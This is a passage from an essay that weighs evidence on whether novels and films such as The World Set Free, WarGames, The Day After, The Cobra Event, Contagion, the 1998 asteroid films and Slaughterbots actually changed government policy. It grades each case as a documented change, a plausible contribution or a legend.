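A story can also influence decisions without recruiting anyone, if someone already in power reads or sees it. Defenders of science fiction cite some famous examples, mostly about nuclear weapons, which can be checked against the diaries, memos and patents of the people involved. Some are documented changes, where a record or a participant ties a particular decision to the story. Others are plausible contributions, where the decision-makers probably knew the story but had other good reasons to act. The rest are legends that the dates or documents contradict.

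### Wells and the secret patent

H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into *The World Set Free* in 1914, taking his physics from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year in London, while irritated by a report that Ernest Rutherford had called talk of atomic power "moonshine". If an atom gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one, each generation of the reaction is twice as large as the last. After about 80 doublings, the reaction will have split roughly as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains.

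Szilard did not get the idea of a neutron chain reaction from H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, as is often claimed. The bombs in the novel use an invented element that keeps exploding for weeks once set off, and the neutron was not discovered until 1932. Szilard recalled that the book impressed him but that he took it as fiction.

There is better evidence that Wells taught Szilard to be careful. Szilard applied for patents on the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean, "and I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". His recollection may be unreliable, but in March 1934 he had also sent the industrialist Hugo Hirst some pages of Wells's novel, with a letter suggesting that writers might forecast the uses of the new physics better than scientists. So he was thinking about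 Wells at the time, and the secret patent counts as a documented change in his behavior.

It was a small change. Szilard hadn't yet found an element that would work, and when he asked other physicists in 1939 to keep their neutron results secret, a group in Paris published anyway. That summer, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, he helped draft Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, which helped start the American bomb programme. Wells had shown him the danger, but the situation in 1939 decided how he responded, and he ended up helping to make the weapon.

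### Locks and a hotline

In Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958), an American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union on his own authority. Stanley Kubrick turned it into the comedy *Dr. Strangelove*, released in January 1964. In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that was also filmed, an electronic fault sends the bombers.

President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, a few months before *Fail-Safe* was published and a year and a half before *Dr. Strangelove* reached cinemas. These locks, called permissive action links, stop a crew from arming a weapon until they enter a code held by a higher authority. Film fans sometimes credit these stories with changes that made such an attack impossible, and the locks are the obvious candidate. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the air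 force, had recommended locks of this kind in 1958. At the end of 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and were alarmed to see American bombs on allied aircraft with hardly anyone guarding them.

The films also did little to speed up the rest of the work, and the story that they led to the locks is a legend. Both are about long-range bombers based in the United States, and those bombers had no coded locks until the 1970s.

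*Red Alert* came out early enough that it could have influenced the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The strategist Thomas Schelling discussed the novel in a 1960 article on how a war might start by accident, and he later credited it with making governments more aware that their leaders needed a direct line to each other. But the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had been campaigning for a hotline since before the Cuban missile crisis, and during the crisis urgent messages took hours to arrive. The novel plausibly contributed to the hotline, though the crisis probably contributed much more.

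### Reagan and *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the ABC network showed *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it, according to a note beside Reagan's diary entry for that day. Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March 1983, but in a speech in January 1984 he imagined an ordinary Soviet couple getting on well with an American one.

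Reagan had watched the film at Camp David more than a month before the broadcast. In a *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called it very effective and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". A few lines later he wrote that his own reaction was that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Two days before the broadcast, he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to "keep on doing what we're doing", with his secretary of state, George Shultz, appearing on ABC straight afterwards. Gizmodo concludes that Reagan thought the film validated his policy, which fits the diary better than the idea that it changed his mind.

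Reagan also had other reasons to be frightened. In the same November entry, he wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. That day he had a "most sobering" briefing on the plans for nuclear war, which he had asked for in October 1981. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes a crash course in nuclear command that he took in November 1981, including a flight on the airborne command post. According to the National Security Archive, he concluded from intelligence reports on Soviet fears of an attack in 1983 that "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to discuss it with the Soviets face to face.

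Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched many films with the Reagans, denies that films changed the president's Soviet policy. He says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that Reagan had formed his opinions long before. Loyalty probably inclines Weinberg to describe a president with settled views, but the 1981 briefings partly support his account. Even so, Reagan could have wanted a strong deterrent and become more afraid of using it, so *The Day After* remains a plausible influence, though not a strong one.

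The best-known evidence of the influence of *The Day After* is a telegram that its director, Nicholas Meyer, has said is a myth. Reagan supposedly sent it to Meyer after arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev, to say that the film had played a part.

### What it did to its audience

The film could still have put pressure on Reagan through voters. Researchers knew about the broadcast in advance, so several teams were able to survey its effect on public opinion. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans by telephone just before and just after it, and found hardly any change in their opinions. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman surveyed the same people before and after the broadcast and found modest, uneven effects.

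These results are evidence against the idea that a single powerful film can change public opinion. But most Americans already supported a nuclear weapons freeze, so the film had limited room to persuade them. It had also been in the news for weeks, so some people may have changed their minds before the first interview.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't solve the problem, because people who choose to spend an evening watching a nuclear war differ from people who don't. It is better to compare how far each group moved. If *V* is the share of viewers who support a freeze and *N* the share of non-viewers, before (1) and after (2) the broadcast, the estimated effect of watching is

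(*V*₂ − *V*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁).

Suppose that viewers go from 70% to 74% and non-viewers from 60% to 63%. Three of the viewers' four points would probably have come anyway, from the news or ordinary drift, which leaves one point for the film. But if non-viewers also changed their minds after hearing about the film, the subtraction removes part of its influence. None of these surveys can show whether the film changed the mind of one particular viewer, the president.

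### *WarGames* and the president's question

In *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally dials into the military's NORAD computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Kaplan's *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) uses interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library to trace American computer security policy back to the film.

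Kaplan starts in 1967, when Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at RAND, wrote a paper about the planned ARPANET. Ware warned that if many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, somebody with the right skills could get in and read whatever was there. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Kaplan recalls asking the man who then ran ARPA what had happened to the warning. The man told him that his engineers had asked not to be saddled with a security requirement, which they said was like telling the Wright brothers that their first plane must carry 20 passengers for 50 miles.

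More than ten years later, the screenwriters Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes needed to know whether their plot could happen. A hacker friend had told them about software that dials every number in an area code until another computer answers, but they doubted that the military connected its computers to public telephone lines. Lasker lived near RAND, whose press office sent the two men to Ware, who had helped to design the software for the real NORAD computer. Ware told them the plot was possible. He said the system was supposed to be closed, but some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open.

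According to MEL Magazine, Lasker arranged for Reagan to see the film by going through Nancy Reagan's office. As a boy, he had served hors d'oeuvres to the Reagans at his parents' dinner parties. The Reagan Library's list of presidential screenings confirms that Reagan saw the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June. Weinberg, who was in the room, remembers that Nancy Reagan broke the silence at the end by asking, "Could that really happen?"

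The following Wednesday, Kaplan writes, Reagan was discussing arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress when he put down his index cards and told them the plot. Some of them tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey said he would look into it.

The records fit this account but don't prove it. The White House's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) for 8 June list Vessey as a participant and name 16 members of Congress who came. Reagan's diary for that day covers the meeting but doesn't mention the film. The omission means little, since the library's list of screenings also omits *The Day After*, which he certainly watched. Weinberg separately says that Reagan brought up *WarGames* with a group of congressmen.

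A week later Vessey replied, "the problem is much worse than you think." He could answer so quickly because his staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham was an old friend of Ware's. He also knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, so he had good reason to think somebody could do the same to the United States.

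### From the question to the directive

Kaplan describes the next 15 months as a series of memos and studies that ended in a presidential directive. The draft *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (September 1983) shows part of this process. According to the CIA cover note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. According to the note, including computers was a significant and controversial change. The note doesn't mention the film or Reagan's question.

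The directive may have had two origins. Officials were revising an old policy, which they might have done anyway, and somebody added computers to it that summer, after the president asked about them. Real teenagers from Milwaukee had also been breaking into computers, which was another reason to add them. But participants told Kaplan that the president's question started the process, and the dates are consistent with their account. The change is documented, but the film probably had more effect on when the policy came and how senior the people who cared about it were than on what it said, because the NSA already knew what it wanted to write.

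Reagan signed the directive, NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) required agencies to secure any system that handled classified information, and to protect other sensitive government information in proportion to the threat. A steering group of senior officials would oversee the work, and a committee from more than 20 departments and agencies would write the detailed policies. The director of the NSA became national manager, with authority to examine government computers for weaknesses and approve security standards.

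The directive gave the NSA less power than Kaplan describes. Kaplan writes that it put the agency in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including business and personal ones. But the power to examine systems covered only the government's, and private companies were to be "encouraged, advised, and, where appropriate, assisted". The directive still reached well beyond military secrets, and it told officials to identify sensitive information in private hands. A civil libertarian would understandably object to giving that job to an agency that intercepts communications.

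GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), an early review by Congress's auditors, called the directive a positive step. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group went further with its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, then got a law passed that moved responsibility for the security of civilian agencies' unclassified computers from the NSA to the National Bureau of Standards. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a revised version of the directive, the White House's *National Security Directive 42* (1990).

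The committee did come into being, although MEL Magazine reports that worries about privacy prevented it. NSA's *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* (1987), a guide to securing office computers, invites readers to order more copies from the committee's executive secretary. But the directive didn't make the military secure. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that official attention soon lapsed. Around 1997, about 14 years after Vessey told the president how bad the problem was, an NSA team using equipment that anyone could buy got into the Defense Department's networks during an exercise and wrote fake emails there.

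### Hackers, laws and the other half of the film

*WarGames* also gets credit for the first federal laws against hacking, in 1984 and 1986. It plausibly contributed to them, but Congress was considering such laws before the film came out. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, says in MEL Magazine that members of Congress watched clips from the film at hearings and that somebody described it as a realistic picture of the threat. A House subcommittee had held a hearing on a computer crime bill in September 1982, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984). In 1983 House members introduced six bills on the subject and held hearings on the Milwaukee group, according to *Attacks on computers* (1984).

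*WarGames* had some influence on hackers, too. The Harvard Crimson (1984) describes a student and his friends who broke into the computer of the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center 80 times, read patients' records, and at least twice shut down the system that planned treatment. Spurred by the film, they programmed the computer to accept its password, "Joshua". They might have broken in without the film, but it evidently made breaking in look like fun. It may also have led lawmakers to focus on teenagers with modems, when dishonest employees with authorised access were a much greater danger to most organisations.

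Officials responded to only half of the plot of *WarGames*. The boy's phone call is dangerous because the military has already replaced the officers in the missile silos with a computer. The computer can't tell a game from a war, and it keeps trying to win after the boy has stopped playing. The premise is similar to that of *Colossus*, and it was a real concern at the time. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, told the screenwriters that the Defense Department kept trying to get humans "out of the loop" to speed things up. He loved the film's message that humans should stay in the loop.

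Yet the declassified text of NSDD-145 does not address how much authority a computer should have over missiles. David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers partly based their hero, believes the film also put more humans in the loop, but he offers no evidence. So although this film about a dangerous AI is the best precedent for such fiction, it led the government to worry about hackers instead.

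### What the stronger cases share

Vessey could answer Reagan's question about hackers in a week, but nobody could have told Reagan that quickly how far to trust machines in a nuclear crisis. The other cases differ in similar ways.

| Story and result | Who could act | Question they could check | Experts already at work | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The World Set Free*: Szilard's secret patent | Szilard | Can a chain reaction release atomic energy? | Szilard himself | Documented change |
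| *Red Alert*: the hotline | Two governments | How fast can leaders reach each other? | Schelling and other strategists | Plausible contribution |
| *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*: weapon locks | Kennedy | Can a crew arm a bomb without permission? | RAND | Legend |
| *The Day After*: Reagan's Soviet policy | Reagan | None | Military planners and diplomats | Plausible contribution |
| *WarGames*: NSDD-145 | Reagan | Can an outsider get into military computers? | Ware and the NSA | Documented change |
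| *WarGames*: laws against hacking | Congress | Does existing law cover hacking? | House subcommittees | Plausible contribution |

President Reagan saw both films. *WarGames* pointed to a particular fault, and an expert could tell him whether it existed. *The Day After* had a larger audience but gave him nothing to investigate, since he already knew that a nuclear war would destroy Kansas. Supporters of arms cuts and supporters of new missiles could both leave the film more convinced, and Reagan planned to use it to support his existing policy.

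David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect" and extends it to scientists who advised on films about pandemics and asteroids. He compares such films to the Ghost of Christmas Future, who shows Scrooge something terrible that he can still prevent. But people remember the films that influenced policy. The Reagan Library lists more than 350 screenings, and very few of them have any claim to have done so. In June 1986 Reagan watched *Short Circuit*, in which a military robot comes to life and escapes, but the film is not known to have led to any directive on robots.

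The weapon locks are a reason not to read too much into the table. Kennedy could act, the question was easy to check and experts had an answer ready, so the government adopted the locks without any help from the films. When those conditions hold, a government may be about to act anyway, and a story that appears at the right moment gets the credit. Ware's experience is the best evidence against this explanation. He had the expertise, a seat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and a problem that anyone with a telephone and a computer could demonstrate, yet his warning did not reach a president for 16 years.

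## What films and novels did for pandemics and asteroids

Fifteen years after Reagan asked his general about *WarGames*, Bill Clinton took Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* to his experts. A molecular biologist had urged him to read the new novel in 1997 at Renaissance Weekend, a private gathering of prominent people. Crowley's *Germs*, a review of a book about biological weapons, describes how the novel's mad scientist releases an engineered virus in New York and the victims claw out their own eyes. The novel badly frightened Clinton, who began urging other people to read it.

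### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Clinton met with scientists and Cabinet members in April 1998 to discuss bioterrorism. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, whom Time quotes, writes that he did so "as a result of having read" the novel. Critics thought this was a poor way to make policy. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the plan to spend hundreds of millions of dollars an exaggerated response to a work of fiction. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dated the administration's fears to when the novel topped the president's reading list.

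These accounts are less independent than they look. MIT Technology Review relied on a report in the *New York Times*. The Texas Observer (2001) makes the strongest claim, that the novel did more than military prodding to interest Clinton in biodefence, but it is summarising *Germs*, a book by three *Times* reporters. Two of them, Judith Miller and William Broad, had interviewed Clinton in January 1999. When he mentioned a novel by Preston, they asked which one had impressed him. He named *The Cobra Event*, and one of them replied, "That's the one," so they had evidently heard the story already.

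Clinton's own answer in Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999) is longer and less dramatic. He listed the World Trade Center bombing, the attack on the Tokyo subway, Oklahoma City and the size of the old Soviet weapons programmes before he mentioned novels. That same day, his national security adviser had teased him that nobody else was thinking about the subject when he first raised it six years earlier. Clinton did say that Preston's sources seemed fairly credible, and that novelists who imagine the future are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

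The dates support Clinton. In 1996, before Preston's novel came out, Congress passed a law on defence against weapons of mass destruction, and Clinton ordered better surveillance of infectious diseases. By the standard applied to *WarGames*, the April meeting is a documented change, but the novel's contribution to the spending is only plausible. The novel probably made a president who was already worried act sooner and more visibly.

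It is harder to say whether he worried about the right thing. According to Time, experts soon debunked the idea that a virus like Preston's could exist, but the gaps in emergency preparedness were real. The government began stockpiling medicines for use after an attack, and the novel may have helped to bring that about. Supplies from the stockpile went to New York on 11 September 2001. In 2020, however, the stockpile was badly short of masks, because later governments had not replaced most of those given out during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

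### Hancock and *Contagion*

Steven Soderbergh's film *Contagion* (2011) follows a new virus around the world. The epidemiologist Ian Lipkin helped the filmmakers invent the virus, using the real Nipah virus as a model, and Larry Brilliant, who had worked on eradicating smallpox, advised them. In one scene, an investigator explains to local officials how to calculate the number of people each patient infects. Near the end, scientists have a vaccine but not enough of it, so the government draws birthdays in a lottery to decide who gets it first.

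Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, remembered the vaccine scenes in *Contagion*. According to *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him* (Grafton-Green, 2021), he said the film wasn't his "primary source of advice", but that he had known demand for a vaccine would be huge. In the BBC's *Covid*, he also credits it with showing that there would be a "huge row" over who got vaccinated first, which led Britain to publish an order of priority early. VICE's *UK Health Secretary Says 'Contagion' Influenced His Vaccine Plan* says he reportedly overruled officials who advised him to order 30 million doses, and ordered 100 million.

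At two doses per person, 30 million doses would have covered 15 million people in a country of about 67 million, and 100 million would have covered 50 million. A minister could work that out without having seen the film, and Britain already had a standing expert committee whose job includes advising on who should get a vaccine first. But Hancock had to decide before anyone knew that the vaccine would work, and the film's vivid picture of a shortage may have made him more willing to risk buying too much.

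Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, explains Hancock's praise for the film less flatteringly, as a way to talk about a success without drawing attention to failures outside his department. Hancock gave the interview in February 2021, when vaccination was going well and he had an incentive to appear far-sighted. A message about *Contagion* from spring 2020, like Szilard's letter about Wells, would be much better evidence than this interview.

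Hancock's story is also selective. *Contagion* shows a good deal of contact tracing, yet Britain largely stopped tracing contacts in March 2020, and its hospitals ran short of protective equipment. If Hancock learned about vaccines from the film, it is unclear why he didn't learn the rest. The film plausibly contributed to the vaccine order, but the case is weaker than for *The Cobra Event* because Hancock is the only witness.

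### Horror fans in the pandemic

Ordinary viewers turned to *Contagion* too. *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, a paper on why people enjoy horror films, notes that the film became one of the ten most rented of 2020, nine years after its release. Many of them watched it during the pandemic, so for them it was hardly a rehearsal. Researchers who wanted to find out whether frightening films had prepared anyone needed to know what people had watched before the pandemic.

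*Pandemic Practice* (2021), by the psychologist Coltan Scrivner and colleagues, surveyed 310 people in the early months of COVID-19 about which kinds of film they liked, how they were coping and how well prepared they had been. It measured coping by distress, such as anxiety and poor sleep, and by positive feelings, such as still being able to enjoy life. Fans of horror reported coping better. Fans of films about zombies, alien invasions and the apocalypse reported both coping better and having been better prepared.

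Of all the research on frightening stories, this study comes closest to testing the rehearsal claim, because its participants were living through a real disaster. But in a study of this size, an association can be small and still pass the usual test of statistical significance. With 310 people, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough, and that accounts for only about 1% of the differences between people (0.11² ≈ 0.012).

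The larger difficulty is that people chose for themselves whether to watch horror films. Someone who doesn't frighten easily is more likely to enjoy them and also more likely to stay calm in a pandemic, even if the films have no effect. Scrivner and colleagues found that people high in morbid curiosity, a lasting interest in unpleasant subjects, also did better on the positive side of coping, which makes this kind of explanation hard to dismiss. Likewise, people who already prepare for disasters may enjoy films about the collapse of civilisation. All the answers were self-reports, so zombie film fans who said they had been well prepared may only have felt that way.

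Even if the films helped people cope, Susan Sontag's worry that such films numb their audience would remain. A person who sleeps well during an epidemic may have learned to manage fear, or may not be taking the epidemic seriously enough. The answers about preparedness better support the defenders' case, but the study would also have needed to record what people did, such as when they began to stay at home.

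Stories clearly weren't enough to prepare whole countries. By 2020 Americans had been reading and watching outbreak stories for decades, including *The Andromeda Strain*, *Outbreak* and Preston's books. In October 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and Britain second, but both did badly against COVID-19 a few months later. They might have done even worse without the stories. But South Korea, which did much better at first, had an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015 and then changed its rules so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly.

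### Spaceguard before the films

Asteroids are the defenders' most encouraging case, because people acted before a disaster. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), people respond to a large impact in northern Italy by setting up a survey called Spaceguard to find other dangerous objects. In 1992, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* proposed a real network of telescopes for the same purpose and said it had borrowed the name from Clarke.

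As with John Brunner and the computer worm, the only documented debt is the name. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) is an account of the science by an astronomer who took part in much of it. The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the danger in 1941, and in the late 1960s a class at MIT worked out how to stop the asteroid Icarus if it were heading for Earth. Neither led to any programme. Chapman mentions Clarke's novel among the things that "perhaps (or perhaps not)" helped to bring scientists together on the subject around 1980. Clarke himself didn't claim much credit. In an essay on the science site Hayadan, he traced a proposed law on asteroid searches to NASA's 1992 workshop and a comet.

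Chapman's history also shows that the scientists achieved little by lobbying alone. He and the astronomer David Morrison published a book in 1989 warning of the danger, and Morrison briefed congressional staff. A society of aerospace engineers lobbied too, and in 1990 Congress told NASA to study the problem. The resulting plan called for six telescopes at a cost of about $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run them. NASA found less than $500,000 for searches in 1993. Officials worried about what Chapman calls the "giggle factor", and columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle when he expressed concern about asteroids.

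### The comet, the scare and the two films

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth. Before the last fragment hit, Congress asked NASA for a new plan. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, an account by Landis, Johnson and Fast of NASA, credits the comet with "significant impetus" and doesn't mention any film.

But the comet didn't lead to the funding either. Congress received the new plan, which would have cost about $60 million over 15 years, in August 1995, along with NASA's advice not to start it because budgets were tight. By then public interest had faded, and Congress held no hearings on the plan.

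NASA returned to the subject before the films appeared. At a meeting in May 1997, its managers and advisers ranked the danger of impacts high on a list of themes for the agency, and NASA's strategic plan soon included the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of the dangerous asteroids wider than a kilometre. Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher, who led its solar system exploration, arranged a meeting for 17 March to discuss how to improve the searches. Six days before the meeting, an astronomer announced that an asteroid a mile wide might hit the Earth in 2028. His colleagues corrected him the next day, but the story had already made headlines around the world.

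*Deep Impact*, in which a comet threatens to kill everyone, opened in May 1998, and *Armageddon*, in which oil drillers try to blow up an asteroid the size of Texas, followed in July. A House subcommittee held a hearing between the two releases, on 21 May. In his history, Chapman writes that the March scare revived Congress's interest and that the hearing took place just before both films came out. He misremembered the timing. In his testimony, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (Chapman, 1998), he called *Deep Impact* "the current movie".

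Chapman mentioned the film partly to put it aside. He told the subcommittee that a comet as large as the one in the film hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, and that people could do little about it. He wanted money to look for smaller asteroids, about a mile wide, which hit hundreds of times more often and could still destroy civilisation. Astronomers had found only about 245 of an estimated 2,000 asteroids more than a kilometre across. If they found 90% and showed that none of those would hit, the chance of an unexpected impact from this group would fall by about 90%. Chapman started with a film that everyone knew and then corrected it, as Matthew Yglesias recommends doing with *The Terminator*.

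So the films can't explain why NASA adopted its goal, since it had already done so, but they may have helped to get it funded. At the hearing NASA committed to the goal and promised to roughly double its spending on searches, which had been under $2 million a year. Chapman, who thought *Armageddon* preposterous, wrote that the films were "beginning to force more serious consideration" of the danger. In a poll in early 1993, only a quarter of the public had heard of the danger, but he thought few people remained unaware of it after the summer of 1998. The films plausibly contributed, along with the comet, the false alarm and nine years of lobbying.

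Searching for asteroids also took very little money. National Space Society's *Defending Planet Earth* quotes a 2010 report that put American spending on searches at about $4 million a year. *Armageddon* cost about $140 million to make, enough for 35 years of searching at that rate. Even so, NASA's surveys reached the 90% goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. In 2005 Congress added asteroids wider than 140 metres and gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of them. Landis and colleagues report that more than 60% were still undiscovered when they wrote. Lobbying mattered here too. *Astronomy* reports that Dana Rohrabacher, the congressman who had chaired the 1998 hearing, was still introducing bills to pay for searches years after the films had left cinemas.

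### Why the success may not transfer

The philosopher Toby Ord tells a similar story in an interview that skluug quotes. People saw the comet hit Jupiter, then the films "made quite a splash", and this coincided with support from both parties. He calls it "a real success story" but doubts that it can be repeated for other catastrophic risks. He is slightly wrong that the 1998 films were the first about asteroids. *Meteor* came out in 1979, and NBC showed an expensive miniseries called *Asteroid* in 1997. He may have forgotten them because they were bad. They had much the same plot as the later films but no obvious effect on policy. By the time the 1998 films came out, NASA already had a goal, a costed plan and a sympathetic subcommittee.

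His doubt seems justified. Asteroids have no owners who would lose money from a search. A few astronomers could do most of the work with existing telescopes, and they could measure how much of it was left. Once they have tracked an asteroid well enough, they can predict its path for decades, and it doesn't react to being watched. Pandemic prevention, by contrast, requires inspecting laboratories and farms and paying for hospital beds that may stand empty. Preventing an AI takeover may mean asking rich companies to give up profits and governments to trust their rivals.

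Even with asteroids, stories may have encouraged a worse response alongside the better one. Mellor (2007) argues in *Colliding Worlds* that scientists described asteroids in stories of rescue by technology, which drew them towards military endings. In an example from Chapman's history, Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, and other weapons scientists dominated a 1992 workshop on deflecting asteroids. Some participants wanted to adapt missile defences to shoot down objects so small that they would have burned up in the air anyway. Carl Sagan worried that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. For years the most useful response was to buy better cameras for telescopes, but both 1998 films send astronauts with nuclear bombs.

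### What people practise in an exercise

So far, "rehearsal" has been a metaphor, since an audience only watches. In an organised exercise, the people who would have to respond to a disaster practise doing so. One of the best known is Dark Winter, which several American research institutes ran at an air force base near Washington in June 2001. The former senator Sam Nunn played the president, other former officials played his advisers, and the governor of Oklahoma played himself. The organisers told them that smallpox had broken out in Oklahoma, then that it had spread to other states.

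The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. They had to decide who would get them without knowing how many people had caught the disease or whether there would be another attack. They also had to settle what the president could order a state governor to do. By the end of the second day, when about two weeks had passed in the exercise, the disease was in 25 states and the vaccine was running out.

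*Contagion* has a similar shortage, but Soderbergh has already decided who gets the vaccine. A viewer may disagree with the lottery, but she doesn't have to propose an alternative or defend it to a governor whose state received none. She also can't discover what is wrong with her own hospital's plan, because the film doesn't include it. An exercise can use the hospital's real plan, telephone numbers and mask supply. Slaughter draws a similar distinction in *The Wrath of Khong*, a study of how pulp science fiction affected American policymakers. The stories helped them define their situation and suggested what to do, but did not help them judge the stakes or the chances of success.

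Exercises are still partly fiction. Dark Winter assumed that each early patient would infect ten others, which critics thought far too high. At that rate, one patient leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection (10³), compared with 27 (3³) if each patient infects three others. A player who concluded that smallpox must overwhelm any government would have been generalising from fictional evidence just as much as a fan of *The Terminator*. It is also hard to show what Dark Winter changed. The government bought much more smallpox vaccine afterwards, but the purchase may have been prompted by the real anthrax that had since been posted to journalists and senators.

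Better evidence comes from South Korea. According to a Reuters report of March 2020, health officials there held an exercise in December 2019 about a family who came back from China with a mysterious pneumonia. The team worked out a way to identify an unknown coronavirus and trace the patients' contacts, and used it when the country's first suspected case of COVID-19 appeared a few weeks later. An audience could have taken the same general idea from *Contagion*, but not a working laboratory procedure.

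Practice does not guarantee a good response, though. In October 2016 about 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had not carried out all of the report's recommendations, and those it had carried out were for influenza. In 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic found that Britain had prepared for the wrong disease.

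## Whether fiction has changed AI policy

The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) is a better test of whether fiction can change policy than a studio film about an AI takeover, because its makers wanted a treaty. Studios mostly want to sell tickets, so it may be unfair to expect their films to produce a law. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute produced *Slaughterbots*, which is about autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In the film, a salesman on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones soon kill politicians and students.

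### A film made for diplomats

*AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) describes the film's launch in Geneva during United Nations talks on these weapons. Russell appears at the end of the film to warn that the technology already exists and that there is little time to act. According to Common Dreams (2017), the talks finished that Friday with a report calling for more talks, while Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined a list of 22 countries in favour of a ban. The film may have helped, but governments seldom settle their position on a weapon within a week, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which hosted the screening, had been lobbying them since 2013.

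Digital Trends reports that Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the talks, announced that "the robots are not taking over the world". His remark fits *The Terminator* better than *Slaughterbots*, in which the drones do exactly what their owners want. So even if *Slaughterbots* had led to a treaty, that would have shown that fiction can affect policy on AI weapons, not that takeover stories prepare anyone for misalignment.

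A sequel followed in 2021, just before another UN meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) claims more than 70 million views for the original. Governments at the meeting still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. These talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement however many people have watched the film.

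### What the words "killer robots" do

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons often accuse campaigners of using films to frighten the public. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested part of this accusation by surveying 1,000 Americans and found that support for the campaign was about the same whether the question mentioned "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". The label did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign.

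She and her colleague Kevin Young then tested the effect of the films themselves in an experiment they summarise in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had the films fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither the order of the questions nor calling the weapons killer robots made a significant difference to respondents' views.

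In Young and Carpenter's survey, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. When asked to explain their views in their own words, few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that the public mainly fears the weapons themselves.

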